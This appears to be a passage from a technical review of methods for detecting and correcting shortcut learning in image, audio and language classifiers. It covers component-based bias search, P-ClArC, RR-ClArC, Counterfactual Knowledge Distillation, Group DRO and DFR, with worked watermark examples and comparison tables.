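In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) extract candidate shortcuts from an image classifier's internal activity instead of asking a language model for them. They collect the images that the classifier assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and decompose the activity for each patch into a sum of about ten recurring components. People can interpret a component by looking at the patches that activate it most.

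The next step uses the classifier's mistakes. A waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird still looks like a waterbird, so it probably lacks the shortcut feature, such as water. A landbird that the classifier calls a waterbird probably has it. For each mistake, the researchers change the internal activity slightly in the direction that most improves the answer, then check which components have switched on or off:

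score = ½ × (share of missed waterbirds where the component switches on + share of false waterbirds where it switches off)

Both shares are calculated after subtracting changes in the opposite direction. If a "sea" component switches on for 70 per cent of missed waterbirds and off for 60 per cent of false ones, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag any component that scores above 0.55. On the bird data, the components flagged at this threshold consisted mostly of background.

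They then subtracted the flagged components from the classifier's activity, without retraining the classifier. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the group where the classifier did worst.

| Data | Unchanged | Flagged components removed | Same number of random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background shortcut | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| Hair colour, gender shortcut | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
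| Digits, colour shortcut | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Digits, no shortcut learned | 88.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |

The gains of 17.9 and 10.4 points suggest that the search found something the classifiers wrongly relied on. On the hair-colour data, though, the flagged components matched gender only weakly and showed features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up. The researchers think gender is spread over too much of the face for a single patch to capture it. For the digits, removing the colour components probably also removed information about shape.

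At the working threshold of 0.55 used by Vitry and colleagues, the method flagged an average of between one and two components per classifier even when the classifier had no shortcut, and removing those components lowered accuracy. An auditor should therefore treat a flagged component as something to investigate. Vitry and colleagues say that the method doesn't detect biases that aren't there, because no component in these classifiers scored above 0.7, but that cutoff is higher than their working threshold.

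The method needs class labels, access to the network's internals and enough mistakes to analyse, but no labels for the shortcut. The researchers tested it on benchmarks with a correlation they had built in or strengthened, and they used the known background to choose the threshold.

### Naming shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use a surrogate model to search for shortcuts. They split a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of them, and train a random forest to predict the original classifier's output based on which segments remain. The forest shows which segments matter most.

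They keep the most important 10 per cent and have six audio-language models describe it. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others. A concept counts if at least three of the six audio models produced it. The method requires no access to the classifier's internals and no labels for the shortcut, but a person has to read the final list and decide which concepts are suspicious.

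The researchers trained five classifiers on real recordings chosen so that one class always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. This selection planted the correlations, although the sounds also occur together naturally. The researchers then tested each classifier with and without the accompanying sound to find out which shortcuts it had learned. Recall in the table is the average of accuracy on the target class and accuracy on everything else.

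| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the pipeline clearly identified three of them. A listener could work out that "continuous sound" referred to the wind, but only after replaying the recordings. One of the six audio models named the wind, but the rule requiring three models to agree excluded its answer.

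Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, because the planted sound never appeared in the lists for the dog classifier or for five others trained without the correlations. Those lists did include other unexpected sounds, such as "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" for applause. Crowd noise was common in the recordings, the beeps were probably music cut short, and the explosion was mislabeled applause. An auditor who didn't know which shortcut the researchers had planted would have had to investigate all three.

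### Starting from a partial name

Some searches begin with a broad category and look for the specific cue. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start from a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, and locate where in the image a classifier uses it. They compare heatmaps from three networks: the classifier under audit, a reference classifier trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts the attribute. They subtract what the reference explains, and regions where the audited classifier still resembles the attribute network are evidence of a shortcut.

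They calculate this for every image and sort the results into eight recurring patterns, because an average over the whole dataset could hide a cue that affects only some images. In chest X-rays where they had linked sex to a lung condition, the shortcut patterns concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs. In a hair-colour task, the ten images that best matched one pattern were mostly of blond men, and the classifier misclassified nine of the ten.

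The method requires attribute labels and a balanced training set, and the researchers created the correlations in all five datasets. It can narrow a given attribute, such as sex, to a visual feature, such as breast shadow, but it won't suggest which attribute to test. The evidence that classifiers depend on the marked regions is mixed. Covering shortcut regions had inconsistent effects on the accuracy gap between groups, while covering task-relevant regions usually did clear harm.

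*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges which internal features of a chest X-ray network are spurious. The agent doesn't need to know which cue a network uses, but its instructions list typical shortcuts, including chest drains, electrodes and text in the image.

### Whether the 2022 conclusion still holds

Adebayo and colleagues' result still applies to a person who reads individual explanations without knowing what to look for. The evaluations of UNMASK, the gradient probes and the audio pipeline did not test whether such a person would reject a faulty model. Explanation methods can still find unknown shortcuts, and SpRAy had already found the aeroplane padding in 2019. Searches now compare many examples and generate their own candidate shortcuts, which the methods tested in 2022 mostly did not do.

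Some recent evidence also comes from biases that nobody planted. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches, without a defined task or labels, for unexpected associations in models that match images to text. When the query was "person", one model retrieved pictures of Asian men and women, and of smiling people, more often than their share of the collection would predict. Of 15 associations the researchers could check on a second set of photographs, 14 had the same direction. This supports the claim that the associations belong to the models, but it does not show that they would affect a particular decision.

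Shortcuts without a clear location or a simple description remain hard to find. The 2022 methods missed the blur, and the gradient probes found only fragments of gender. UNMASK cannot detect a shortcut based on topic or style, because its patterns must be simple tests on the text. In one set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of its 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the data had no shortcut or had one that their patterns could not express.

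## Corrections built on explanations

An explanation may show that a model relies on a shortcut, but someone still has to change the model to correct this. Several methods use the explanation to make that change. They need access to the model's internals, so they suit developers better than outside auditors.

### Setting a concept to "unknown"

The hidden-state variant of a causal proxy model allows a simple correction. Wu and colleagues removed the influence of food from a predicted rating by replacing the numbers that the proxy reserves for food with those from a review that didn't mention food. The proxy then treated food as "unknown".

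Wu and colleagues tried this on a copy of BERT and measured the correlation between the predicted overall sentiment and the human labels for each concept. The correction weakened the correlation with food by 57.5 per cent. It also changed the correlations with other concepts, and the researchers suggest studying how to limit such side effects.

These figures are hard to interpret because a concept can correlate with a rating without influencing it. Suppose food and service scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, and a model's rating is their sum. The rating then has a correlation of 0.87 with each of them. If a correction removes food's influence completely, the rating depends on service alone. Its correlation with service rises to 1, but its correlation with food drops only to 0.50, or by 42 per cent, because restaurants with good food tend to have good service. A drop of 57.5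 per cent could therefore mean that the correction removed all of food's influence or only part of it, and changes in the correlations with other concepts may not be damage. CEBaB's edited reviews would allow a better test. If the copy treats food as unknown, its rating should stay the same when an editor changes only what a review says about food.

The test covers one model and doesn't compare the technique with a method designed to remove bias. Food is also a legitimate reason for a restaurant's rating, so the experiment demonstrates the technique without correcting a real bias.

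To use the technique, a developer has to name the concept in advance, obtain labels and approximate counterfactuals for it, train a copy as large as the original, and deploy the copy, because the original stays biased. The correction fails to the extent that the copy holds information about the concept outside the numbers reserved for it. For example, setting food to "unknown" would not remove the influence that "delicious" had through the numbers reserved for service.

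### A watermark that predicts smiling

A single example helps explain the other corrections. Delzer and Bender took 1,000 photographs of celebrities, half of them smiling, and added a watermark to the corner of each. The watermark was fairly opaque in 490 of the 500 smiling photographs and fairly transparent in 490 of the 500 others. They trained a network to recognise smiles on 800 photographs, and it classified 94 per cent of the remaining 200 correctly. On test data where all four combinations of expression and watermark opacity were equally common, its accuracy was 51.3 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

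Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the watermark. For one unsmiling face with an opaque watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" but the watermark counted against that label.

In a simplified version of this network, the internal state for each photograph has two numbers: m is 1 for a smiling mouth and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 for an opaque watermark and 0 for a transparent one. The network computes

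score = m + 3w − 2

and answers "smiling" if the score is above zero. It is right about the 980 photographs in which the watermark matches the mouth and wrong about the other 20.

### Projecting the shortcut out

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a correction called Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. It finds the direction in the network's internal state that stands for the shortcut and gives every image the same value along that direction:

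a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here a is the internal state, v is the shortcut's direction (scaled to length 1) and z is the average state of images without the shortcut. In the example, v is (0, 1) and z has a watermark value of 0, so the projection sets w to 0 for every photograph and leaves m unchanged.

| Photograph | Number | Original score | After projection | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
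| Smiling, opaque watermark | 490 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Smiling, transparent watermark | 10 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Not smiling, transparent watermark | 490 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

The watermark no longer affects the score after the projection, but the network now classifies everyone as "not smiling" because it had relied on the watermark to push scores above zero. A short period of further training, known as fine-tuning, fixes this, and here it only has to change the constant from −2 to −0.5. Delzer and Bender explain that the layers before the projection must stay frozen during fine-tuning, or the network could encode the watermark along a new direction. The original version needed no fine-tuning because it was meant for shortcuts that occur in only one class, where the network already classifies images without the shortcut correctly.

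A real network's internal state has many more than two numbers, and the developer has to estimate the direction from examples. One way is to take photographs from a single class, such as smiling faces, and subtract the average state of those with a transparent watermark from the average state of those with an opaque one. Using a single class keeps the smile from affecting the estimate. If the developer instead compared all 500 photographs with opaque watermarks to all 500 with transparent ones, 98 per cent of the first group would be smiling and only 2 per cent of the second. The difference between the averages would be (0.96, 1), which represents a smile almost as much as a watermark. Projecting it out would make the two largest groups of photographs nearly indistinguishable.

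Developers have often trained a linear classifier to separate images with and without the shortcut, then used its weights as the direction. These weights can point the wrong way even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose the internal state contains p, the watermark plus some noise, and q, the same noise alone. The classifier can isolate the watermark by computing p − q, so its weights are 1 and −1. But adding a watermark to a photograph changes only p. After projecting out the classifier's direction, the watermark would raise both p and q by half the amount it originally raised p, and the later layers could still use it.

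Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *From Hope to Safety*. They added known shortcuts to images and compared the resulting change in a network's internal state with the estimated direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.9 for a correlation-based method and below 0.6 for linear classifiers. With yes-or-no labels, the correlation method gives the same direction as subtracting the average internal state for one label from the average for the other.

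P-ClArC requires someone to identify the shortcut and label a sample of images as having it or not. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to obtain these labels for the watermark data, it marked 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only six of them did. Even if the labels are correct, there may be too few of them. Only eight training photographs in each class of this data have the rarer kind of watermark, so the estimate depends heavily on those few photographs.

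Delzer and Bender usually needed only seconds of computing time to find a direction and one or two minutes to fine-tune the network. Choosing the layer for the projection took more work, because the best layer varied even between two versions of the same hair-colour data.

The projection also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to twelve combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by about 1 percentage point or less in eight of them, but fell by 13 to 64.5 points in the other four. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 19.7 per cent, was in a network that classifies skin lesions. They didn't fine-tune the networks afterwards, which may explain some of the damage, as the table of smiling faces suggests.

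A feature that is a shortcut for one class can also be legitimate evidence for another. In one experiment, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a fish. Projecting out the timestamp made the network worse at recognising digital clocks and other objects that share features with timestamps.

### Penalising sensitivity to the shortcut

Dreyer and colleagues proposed a different correction, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It uses the same kind of direction but leaves the internal state alone. It fine-tunes the network with an extra term in the loss:

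L = L_label + λ(∇f(a)·v)²

L_label is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The gradient ∇f(a) shows how fast the score changes as each number in the internal state increases. Its product with v is therefore the network's sensitivity to the shortcut, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that sensitivity.

For the smile network the gradient is (1, 3), so the sensitivity to the watermark is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. If fine-tuning reduces the watermark's weight to 0.5, the penalty drops to 0.25λ. The label term works against this reduction, because the watermark still predicts 98 per cent of the labels. With a large enough λ, the network can lower its total loss only by relying more on the mouth.

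In a network with several outputs, the penalty can miss a bias because the outputs' sensitivities cancel. If the watermark raises the "smiling" score by 3 and lowers the "not smiling" score by 3, the two sensitivities add up to zero, so the penalty is zero too. Dreyer and colleagues give each output a random plus or minus sign for every image so that the sensitivities don't always cancel. A developer can also penalise a single output. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the tench score, the network kept its accuracy on digital clocks and related objects.

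RR-ClArC requires the same labels as P-ClArC and fails in a similar way if the direction is wrong. Dreyer and colleagues found that it corrected networks much better with directions based on correlations than with those from linear classifiers. It also had smaller side effects than the projection. Across the same twelve combinations, accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 5.5 points. Setting λ too high reduces overall accuracy, especially if the shortcut shares its direction with useful features.

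The penalty also covers only small changes to the training images. A network's output could barely change in response to those and still shift when a watermark goes from transparent to opaque.

Dreyer and colleagues report about 20 per cent more training time for one network. Delzer and Bender put the increase at 10 to 100 per cent per pass through the data, and some of their networks needed more than 200 passes, compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC. They tried values of λ between 0.1 and 10 million and found that small changes in the settings could alter the results drastically. With only two validation photographs in each rare group, they often couldn't tell which settings were best.

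### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can correct only a shortcut that someone has already identified. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) started from a case where the shortcut was unknown. An industry partner had given the researchers a network that distinguished early from later stages of ovarian follicles in rats. The stage should be judged by the layers of cells around the egg. Heatmaps suggested that the network was using something else, but didn't show what. The researchers then generated altered images that changed the decision of a classifier trained on the same data, and the follicles in these images were larger or smaller than in the originals. The classifier was relying on size, which usually correlates with the stage but doesn't define it.

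Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) turns such images into training data. The biased network is the student, and the teacher is a person or model that can do the task properly. In its current form the method works as follows:

1. For each training image, generate a small, realistic change that flips the student's decision.
2. Have the teacher judge whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
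3. If it doesn't, add it to the training data with its old label. If it does, discard it.
4. Retrain the student, and repeat if necessary.

For example, an unsmiling face with a transparent watermark might have a score of −2. To flip the decision, the generator has to raise the score above zero. A full smile would raise it only to −1, but increasing the watermark's opacity to 0.7 raises it to 0.1, so the smallest change that flips the decision is to the watermark. The teacher sees that the face still isn't smiling, so the photograph goes into the training data labelled "not smiling".

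The new photograph belongs to a group with only ten members in the original data, unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark. Smiling faces produce the opposite case, smiles with a transparent watermark. As these groups grow, the watermark stops predicting the label. Suppose retraining gives

score = 3m + 0.2w − 1.5

After the correction, an opaque watermark raises the score of the same unsmiling face only to −1.3, so the generator has to change the mouth. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) saw this shift in their own images in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, where the generator altered the watermark before the correction and the facial expression afterwards.

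The 2023 version also kept the images that the teacher accepted and gave them their new label. Delzer and Bender, who helped develop the method, discard these images because such images tend to fall into groups that are already large.

CFKD doesn't need labels for the shortcut or existing examples of the rare groups, because it generates those examples itself. Bender and colleagues found in 2025 that it still worked when the watermark matched the mouth in every training photograph. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can't estimate a direction from such data because neither class contains both kinds of watermark.

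### What the generator has to get right

Changing pixels directly usually flips a network's decision by adding faint noise that people can't interpret. CFKD therefore uses a generative model, trained on the same images as the student, to keep the changes realistic. The 2025 version uses a generator called SCE, which also distils the student into a surrogate with smoother responses and searches for changes on the surrogate. If the surrogate failed to reproduce the student's shortcut, the altered images might not reveal it.

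SCE tries to change one feature at a time. If it added both a smile and an opaque watermark to a face, the teacher would see the smile and accept the image, and the student's reliance on the watermark would go uncorrected. When SCE makes several versions of one image, it also blocks changes it has already used, so later versions show other features the student relies on.

The correction can fail when the generator is weaker. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with an older generator called ACE, the correction worked about as well on the watermark photographs but had no effect on cancer-tissue images or on simple pictures of squares. Using another generator, DiME, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 55.3 to 48.4 per cent.

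Even SCE failed on one version of the tissue data, where the correction left average accuracy across groups unchanged. Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why. The altered images looked plausible to them, but judging such images takes expertise in pathology.

CFKD needed the most resources of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested. They made four altered versions of each of the 1,000 watermark photographs, which would give a human teacher up to 4,000 images to judge. Having many classes adds to the work, because each altered image tests only one change of class. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a faster generator to reduce the computing time. It also lets a teacher work with groups of similar changes, which the 2023 paper had tried with SpRAy.

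### Imitating a better teacher

To remove a bias, CFKD trains the biased model to imitate a different, better teacher, whereas a surrogate imitates the model whose bias is in question. The altered images also break the spurious correlation, so the biased model can't match the teacher by relying on the shortcut.

The result therefore depends on the teacher. Most of the experiments use an "oracle", a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes large tests easy to repeat, but Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it is unrealistic, because a developer who had such data should train the student on it directly. In practice the teacher would be a human expert. There is less evidence for human teachers, though they performed about as well as the oracle in one of the 2023 experiments and improved the student in a 2025 test on the squares.

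Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random, and the student did no better than chance. So the extra images alone don't explain the improvement.

A teacher that shared the student's bias would be harder to notice. If the teacher also mistook an opaque watermark for a smile, it would accept the altered photographs as correct, and CFKD would discard the images needed to fix the problem. CFKD chooses the best version of the student by "feedback accuracy", the share of altered images that the teacher accepts, because ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. A student and teacher that both relied on the watermark could score close to 100 per cent, so this measure would not reveal the shared bias.

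## How explanation-based correction compares with dedicated mitigation methods

P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation all start from an explanation of what a biased network relies on. Most other mitigation methods instead measure the network's accuracy on different groups of examples and retrain it so that the neglected groups count for more. The watermark photographs form four such groups: smiling and unsmiling faces, each with an opaque or a transparent watermark.

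### Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting and Just Train Twice

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even when a network fails on small groups. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on the 980 photographs whose watermark matches the mouth and 3.0 on the other 20, while a second has a loss of 0.3 on every photograph. Their average losses are 0.158 and 0.3, so ordinary training favours the first network, although it does badly on the 20 exceptions.

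Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) would choose the second network, because it compares the networks by their worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(θ; x, y)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and the sum runs over those examples. A refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training. For groups of 8 and 392 photographs, the addition is seven times as large for the smaller group.

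Group DRO has little effect on a network that can memorise its training data. Such a network reaches almost zero loss in every training group by memorising the exceptions, which leaves the method almost nothing to improve. On the hair-colour photographs, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training and Group DRO both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst test group. When they stopped training before the network could memorise the exceptions, Group DRO scored 88.3 per cent and ordinary training scored 25.0 per cent. Strong penalties on large weights had a similar effect on the image tasks. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that, on a language model with 3 billion parameters, a variant of Group DRO also works best with strong penalties.

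Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a biased network has usually learned the right features but gives them too little weight. They trained a network on bird photographs in which the background matched the bird 95 per cent of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent on ordinary test photographs and 93.7 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4 per cent on ordinary photographs and 94 per cent on grey backgrounds.

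DFR therefore keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer fitted to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the smile network, whose score is m + 3w − 2, m already represents the mouth, so the new layer only has to stop using w. The method can't recover a proper feature that the network never learned. Networks sometimes fail to learn it when the shortcut predicts every label and the proper feature is much more complex. DFR may also only partly correct a bias. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without their natural textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training a whole network on such images gives 81.4 per cent.

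Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly, collect the set E of training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model to minimise

λ · (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

with λ greater than 1. A briefly trained model tends to follow the shortcut, so its mistakes are often the exceptions. In the bird data, waterbirds on land made up 1.2 per cent of the training images but 19.1 per cent of the mistakes, and the mistakes included 87.5 per cent of all such birds. Swapping each mistake for a random image from the same group hardly changed the result, so the method seems to work by changing the balance of groups.

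The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on the four benchmarks that Lee and Lee used to test distillation. Kirichenko and colleagues collected the figures.

| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 74.9 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Gender | 46.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Negation words | 65.9 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Identity words | 55.6 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

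DFR matches Group DRO with far fewer group labels, but its average accuracy is 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than that of ordinary training. It performed less well on medical data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

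### Methods for language models

Concept erasure changes a model's internal states so that later layers can't recover a concept, such as gender, from them. LEACE, which Toker and colleagues tested as an explanation method, guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept. For example, if one internal number is 0 for every woman's CV and −1 or +1, equally often, for men's CVs, the two groups have the same average, so linear erasure leaves the number unchanged. A later layer can still distinguish the groups by taking the number's absolute value.

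A weaker form of removal, tested on images, was also incomplete. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) added a penalty to Group DRO that pulls together the model's average internal states for images of men and women with the same hair colour. A separate classifier could still recover gender from those states with 72.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.5 per cent without the penalty.

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of the training texts. For example, a developer might swap the names and pronouns in each CV and keep the original label. Every label is then equally common for both genders, so the swapped words no longer predict it. The model can still learn the bias from details that the developer didn't swap, such as part-time work.

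Bender and colleagues point out that such copies don't depend on the model being corrected, whereas Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation generates changes that the model responds to. They tested a cruder kind of untargeted augmentation on images, using a generative model to vary the training photographs without aiming at any feature. On the watermark photographs, this raised accuracy averaged over the four groups from 51.3 to 63.1 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. It made no difference on hair colour, cancer tissue or ovarian follicles.

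Causality-aware post-training is meant for reasoning problems in which only the logic should matter. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) use GPT-4o mini to find the events in a problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replace them with randomly chosen letters. They fine-tune a model on the rewritten problems and their step-by-step solutions, and rewrite new problems the same way before the model answers them. A model that has learned to associate lung cancer with smoking can't use that association if the problem mentions only A and B.

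One method replaces the content of a problem with letters. With 100 training examples, models of about 3 billion parameters that used this method outperformed both larger models and ordinary fine-tuning on two benchmarks, one about cause and effect and one about logical deduction. The advantage held when the test problems described unfamiliar events. The method requires no group labels, but it would be useless for screening CVs, because the content it replaces is the evidence needed to judge candidates.

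### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based corrections with Group DRO and DFR on five image datasets:

| Data | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiles | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of the watermark |
| Hair | Is the person blond? | Gender |
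| Tissue | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour tint of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the follicle at an early or later stage? | Size |

Every dataset except the follicles has two versions. In the two-sided version, the shortcut matches the label in 98 per cent of each class. In the one-sided version, it does so in only one class, and the other is split evenly. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group has eight training images and two validation images. The follicle data contain 1,507 images in which the shortcut and label are naturally correlated, and the smallest group has 93 training images.

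Delzer and Bender trained one biased network per version and applied every correction to it. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, in per cent. Every method that needs group labels had the true ones. CFKD stands for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
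| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiles, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiles, one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Hair, two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Hair, one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tissue, two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
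| Follicles, natural | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

An explanation-based method came first in eight of the nine rows, and CFKD came first in six. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better and that CFKD is the most consistent.

True group labels are rarely available, so they repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. For hair colour, SpRAy tended to group the photographs by background colour instead of gender. On some of the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples. The averages over the five usable versions are:

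| Source of labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 69.6 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 85.0 (uses none) |
| SpRAy | 65.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 85.0 (uses none) |

The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7 per cent on these versions, so DFR gained only 2 points with SpRAy's labels. Individual results varied much more than the averages. On the two-sided squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8 per cent with SpRAy's labels and 79.6 per cent with the true labels, even though SpRAy's were almost perfect. A difference of several points between two methods on one dataset may therefore be due to chance.

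### How far the finding holds

The ranking changes when the measure is worst-group accuracy, which Delzer and Bender also report but treat as secondary. Averaging their results over different sets of data gives:

| Versions included | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| Without the artificial squares | 38.2 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
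| Tissue and follicles only | 51.4 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 49.6 |

CFKD's lead disappears when the squares are excluded, and it scores lowest of the five methods on the medical images. The medical row is based on three versions, and four of the methods tie on the follicles, whose test set has only about 150 images. Even so, this evidence gives a hospital that cares most about its worst-served patients little reason to prefer CFKD.

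Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD, so the comparison isn't independent. The two papers share five settings, and the figures for Group DRO, P-ClArC and CFKD are identical in all five, so the papers should count as one body of evidence, not a replication. DFR's figures differ between the papers by up to 9.4 points, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

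CFKD also learned from an oracle trained on balanced data, while the other methods had no access to knowledge from such data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists training a teacher on balanced data and passing its knowledge to a student as a separate kind of mitigation from explanation-based methods. CFKD's success may therefore owe as much to its oracle as to its explanations. Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. A developer would rarely have either kind of help, but labels showing which photographs have an opaque watermark help less when only eight of the unsmiling faces have one.

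Scarce data put DFR at a particular disadvantage. It needs groups of equal size, so on most of the datasets it had 32 images to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison fair. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before DFR began. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6 per cent of them correctly, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

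Delzer and Bender also attribute DFR's weak results on simple shortcuts to retraining only the last layer. That can't be the main reason, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer in their experiments, and it raised accuracy on the two-sided squares to 94.5 per cent, against 52.1 for DFR. The network evidently had the right features, as Kirichenko and colleagues would expect, but DFR lacked the images needed to identify them.

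Group DRO is normally used to train a network from scratch. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already trained, so their experiments don't show how it would have done from scratch. In seven of the nine versions, the networks already classified every training image correctly, which left little loss to reduce. But they used a strong penalty on large weights and often trained for several hundred passes through the data, which would partly undo the memorising.

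Delzer and Bender chose these conditions because earlier work had shown that Group DRO and DFR do well with hundreds of examples per group. Their result applies to small datasets with very strong shortcuts, which are common in medicine. Bender and colleagues found that DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD with more data, although both still performed worse than CFKD throughout the range tested.

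On larger datasets, methods that use group labels have scored higher than at least one explanation-based correction. On the bird and hair-colour photographs, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy more than 20 points higher than Vitry and colleagues did by removing suspicious components, and DFR and Group DRO did better still. The networks and training differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Vitry and colleagues' method needs neither retraining nor group labels, so it can still be useful where the others can't be used.

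Dedicated methods also have a mixed record. Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat these methods. They say the benchmarks don't include CFKD or RR-ClArC.

The two approaches can also be combined. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava used the text patterns from their explanation method as group labels for retraining BERT's last layer.

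### What each method needs and delivers

All of these corrections change the model, so an outside auditor who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot make them. They differ in what a developer has to know and supply.

| Method | Labels for the shortcut | Examples of the rare groups | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | Required | Define and label the groups |
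| DFR | A balanced set | Required | Define and label the groups |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data only | Required | Define and label the groups |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | A sample | Both kinds of shortcut value in at least one class | Identify the shortcut and label examples |
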